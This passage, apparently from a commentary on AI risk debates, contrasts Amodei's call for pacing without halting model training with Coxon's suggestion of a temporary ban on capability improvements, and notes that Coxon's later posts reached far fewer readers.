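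Amodei and Coxon agree about the danger but not about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had written in his sixth post that the answer might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", so Forlini's complaint that he offered no remedy is a little unfair, though easy to understand. Coxon's third post got only about a sixth as many views as his first, and the sixth presumably got fewer still. Most people who saw him accuse the companies of gambling with their lives never saw him suggest a ban, and the proposal they heard about the following week was Amodei's.
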